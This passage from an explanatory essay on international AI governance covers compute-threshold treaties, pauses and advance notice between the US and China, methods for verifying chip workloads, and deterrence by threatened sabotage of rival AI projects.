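Governments could share the benefits of AI in other ways. Under the agreement that Scher and his co-authors propose, member countries would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members civilian nuclear technology. A country that can count on good AI without building its own has less reason to enter the race.

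### The two effects of openness

Publishing research also shrinks the leader's prize. In Gan's model, immediate and complete publication removes the contest. But publication also helps people outside the leading companies catch up, and the opening calculation suggests that a few more developers could cancel the benefit. Suppose three developers each have a 10 percent chance a year of triggering a race, so that the chance of at least one doing so is 27 percent. If openness halves each developer's chance, the combined chance falls to 14 percent. If it also raises the number of developers to six, the combined chance rises to 26 percent, and with seven it is 30 percent.

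Developers can get some of the benefit without publishing everything. Publishing safety methods and accident reports helps rivals avoid disasters without speeding them up much. A company can also let people use a powerful model without releasing its weights. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear a US ban on their open models, but a ban would not remove copies already downloaded.

### A limit on computing power for everyone

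A shared rule needs something that inspectors can measure. Many proposals set a threshold of computing power above which a developer needs permission or has to stop. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the threshold can apply to the total number of calculations in a training run or to the number that a group of chips can do each second.

The agreement that Scher and his co-authors drafted in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is among the strictest proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. The agreement's limits would depend on the size of the training run.

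| Calculations used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed freely |

Training GPT-4 took about 21 times the maximum allowed compute, and training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored data centre. If each H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take four years to reach the banned amount of computation, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use to anyone trying to evade the ban.

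Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² calculations, which needs no permission, could do what takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

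Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They defend the plan by arguing that a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. Even readers who accept that figure may doubt that the agreement would last for decades, because a single country that left could use its existing chips to move quickly.

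The draft may also be out of date. It controls training and leaves the use of existing models mostly unrestricted, but Scher and his co-authors warned that an AI able to do much of AI research would need controls on its use as well. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. A ban on large training runs would probably achieve less now than in 2025, since developers could use today's models to look for better algorithms.

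#### Shorter pauses and speed limits

Plan A is less demanding. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the United States and China would pause frontier development for a couple of years and then continue under joint controls. Chips would eventually carry software that let either government halt them at any time. Neither country would have to trust the other, but each could also use the software as a weapon in an unrelated dispute. Semafor's reviewer liked the plan's economic optimism but thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

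Limiting the speed of AI progress could still let development continue. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, as Amodei suggests. Lifland still supports giving governments that blocking power, but expects constant disputes about which models are too dangerous. Fist and his co-authors would set danger levels for automated AI research in advance. A company that passed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety or to spreading existing AI. They are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparing to slow it but not starting yet.

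Governments could also begin by giving each other advance notice of AI development instead of limiting it. In the example in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. Development could continue at any speed, but there would be fewer surprises, so mistaken fears would be less likely to escalate. A government that expected its lead to be permanent would still have no reason to give such notice.

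### How far verification has come

In late 2026, inspectors could probably find most large data centres but could not reliably prove what the chips inside were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 methods by how close they are to use. The table gives some examples.

| Readiness | Watching what happens | Proving compliance | Stopping a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Power use, cloud records, trade data | Physical inspection | Export controls, cutting off cloud access |
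| Near-term | Chip registers, location tracking by software | Signed reports from commercial secure chips | Limits on how chips connect to one another |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips that count calculations | Proof of how a model was trained | Off-switches built into chips |

The last row lists the methods that an international treaty would need most. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of its analysis, so a treaty would need further work to rule out training runs on them.

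*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism about detecting forbidden training. Kimpson used a coil around a power cable to record the electric current drawn by an AI chip. A program learned the current's normal patterns from recordings of the chip idle or answering users' questions, with no examples of forbidden training. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which training took place, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 attempts, usually within about three seconds.

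The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if the same rate held for every chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the program has to learn from honest examples. If the operator secretly trained a model during the first recording, the program could accept training as normal and miss it from then on.

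Inspection also reveals information unrelated to compliance. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that the problem will be worse with AI. Records that prove a company has kept to a limit may also show how its laboratory works, or how much computing power a country could mobilise in a crisis. Better AI will extract more information from the same records.

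*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that a pause in training that began today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites, because the tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready. Better tools would let the data centres go back to permitted work, which would make a treaty much cheaper. This is a good reason to pay for research on these tools before anyone has agreed to a treaty.

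Export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checking where chips are, who uses them and for what, and notes that the same checks could later support an international agreement. The checks can detect a violation, but a government still has to act on it.

Some American and Chinese researchers already work together on the subject. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) described ways to turn shared safety goals into claims that each country could check. In the same month Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The two leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said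 this pledge had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, so it will not slow the race.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that cannot agree on limits might still deter one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each major power can sabotage a rival's AI project, for instance with a cyberattack, so none can expect to complete a bid for dominance. They compare this with nuclear deterrence and say they do not advocate attacks. In their view, states already have the means and motive to make such threats, and careful policy could keep this deterrence stable.

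A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat to join the race, because sabotage mainly harms the offender. Sabotage also doesn't require a treaty.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage requires each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to stop it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. A breakthrough in algorithms might leave few visible signs, and a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide or bury its data centres. Nobody has defined how much progress would justify an attack, so a state might wait too long or strike a project that was no threat. Sabotage could also escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres and chip factories, and from there to war.

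The more projects a state watches, the more likely it is to wrongly conclude that one is about to break through. If it watches ten, and has an independent 5 percent chance each year of making this mistake about each one, it will make at least one mistake in about 40 percent of years. Deterrence is therefore more plausible between two governments that closely control their companies than among many private developers, some of whom may not take the threat seriously.

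The threat of sabotage may also make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors who confirm that a data centre complies with the rules also learn where it is and how it gets its power, which a saboteur would want to know. A government that fears an attack may therefore refuse inspections, even though they would show that it has no need to fear one.
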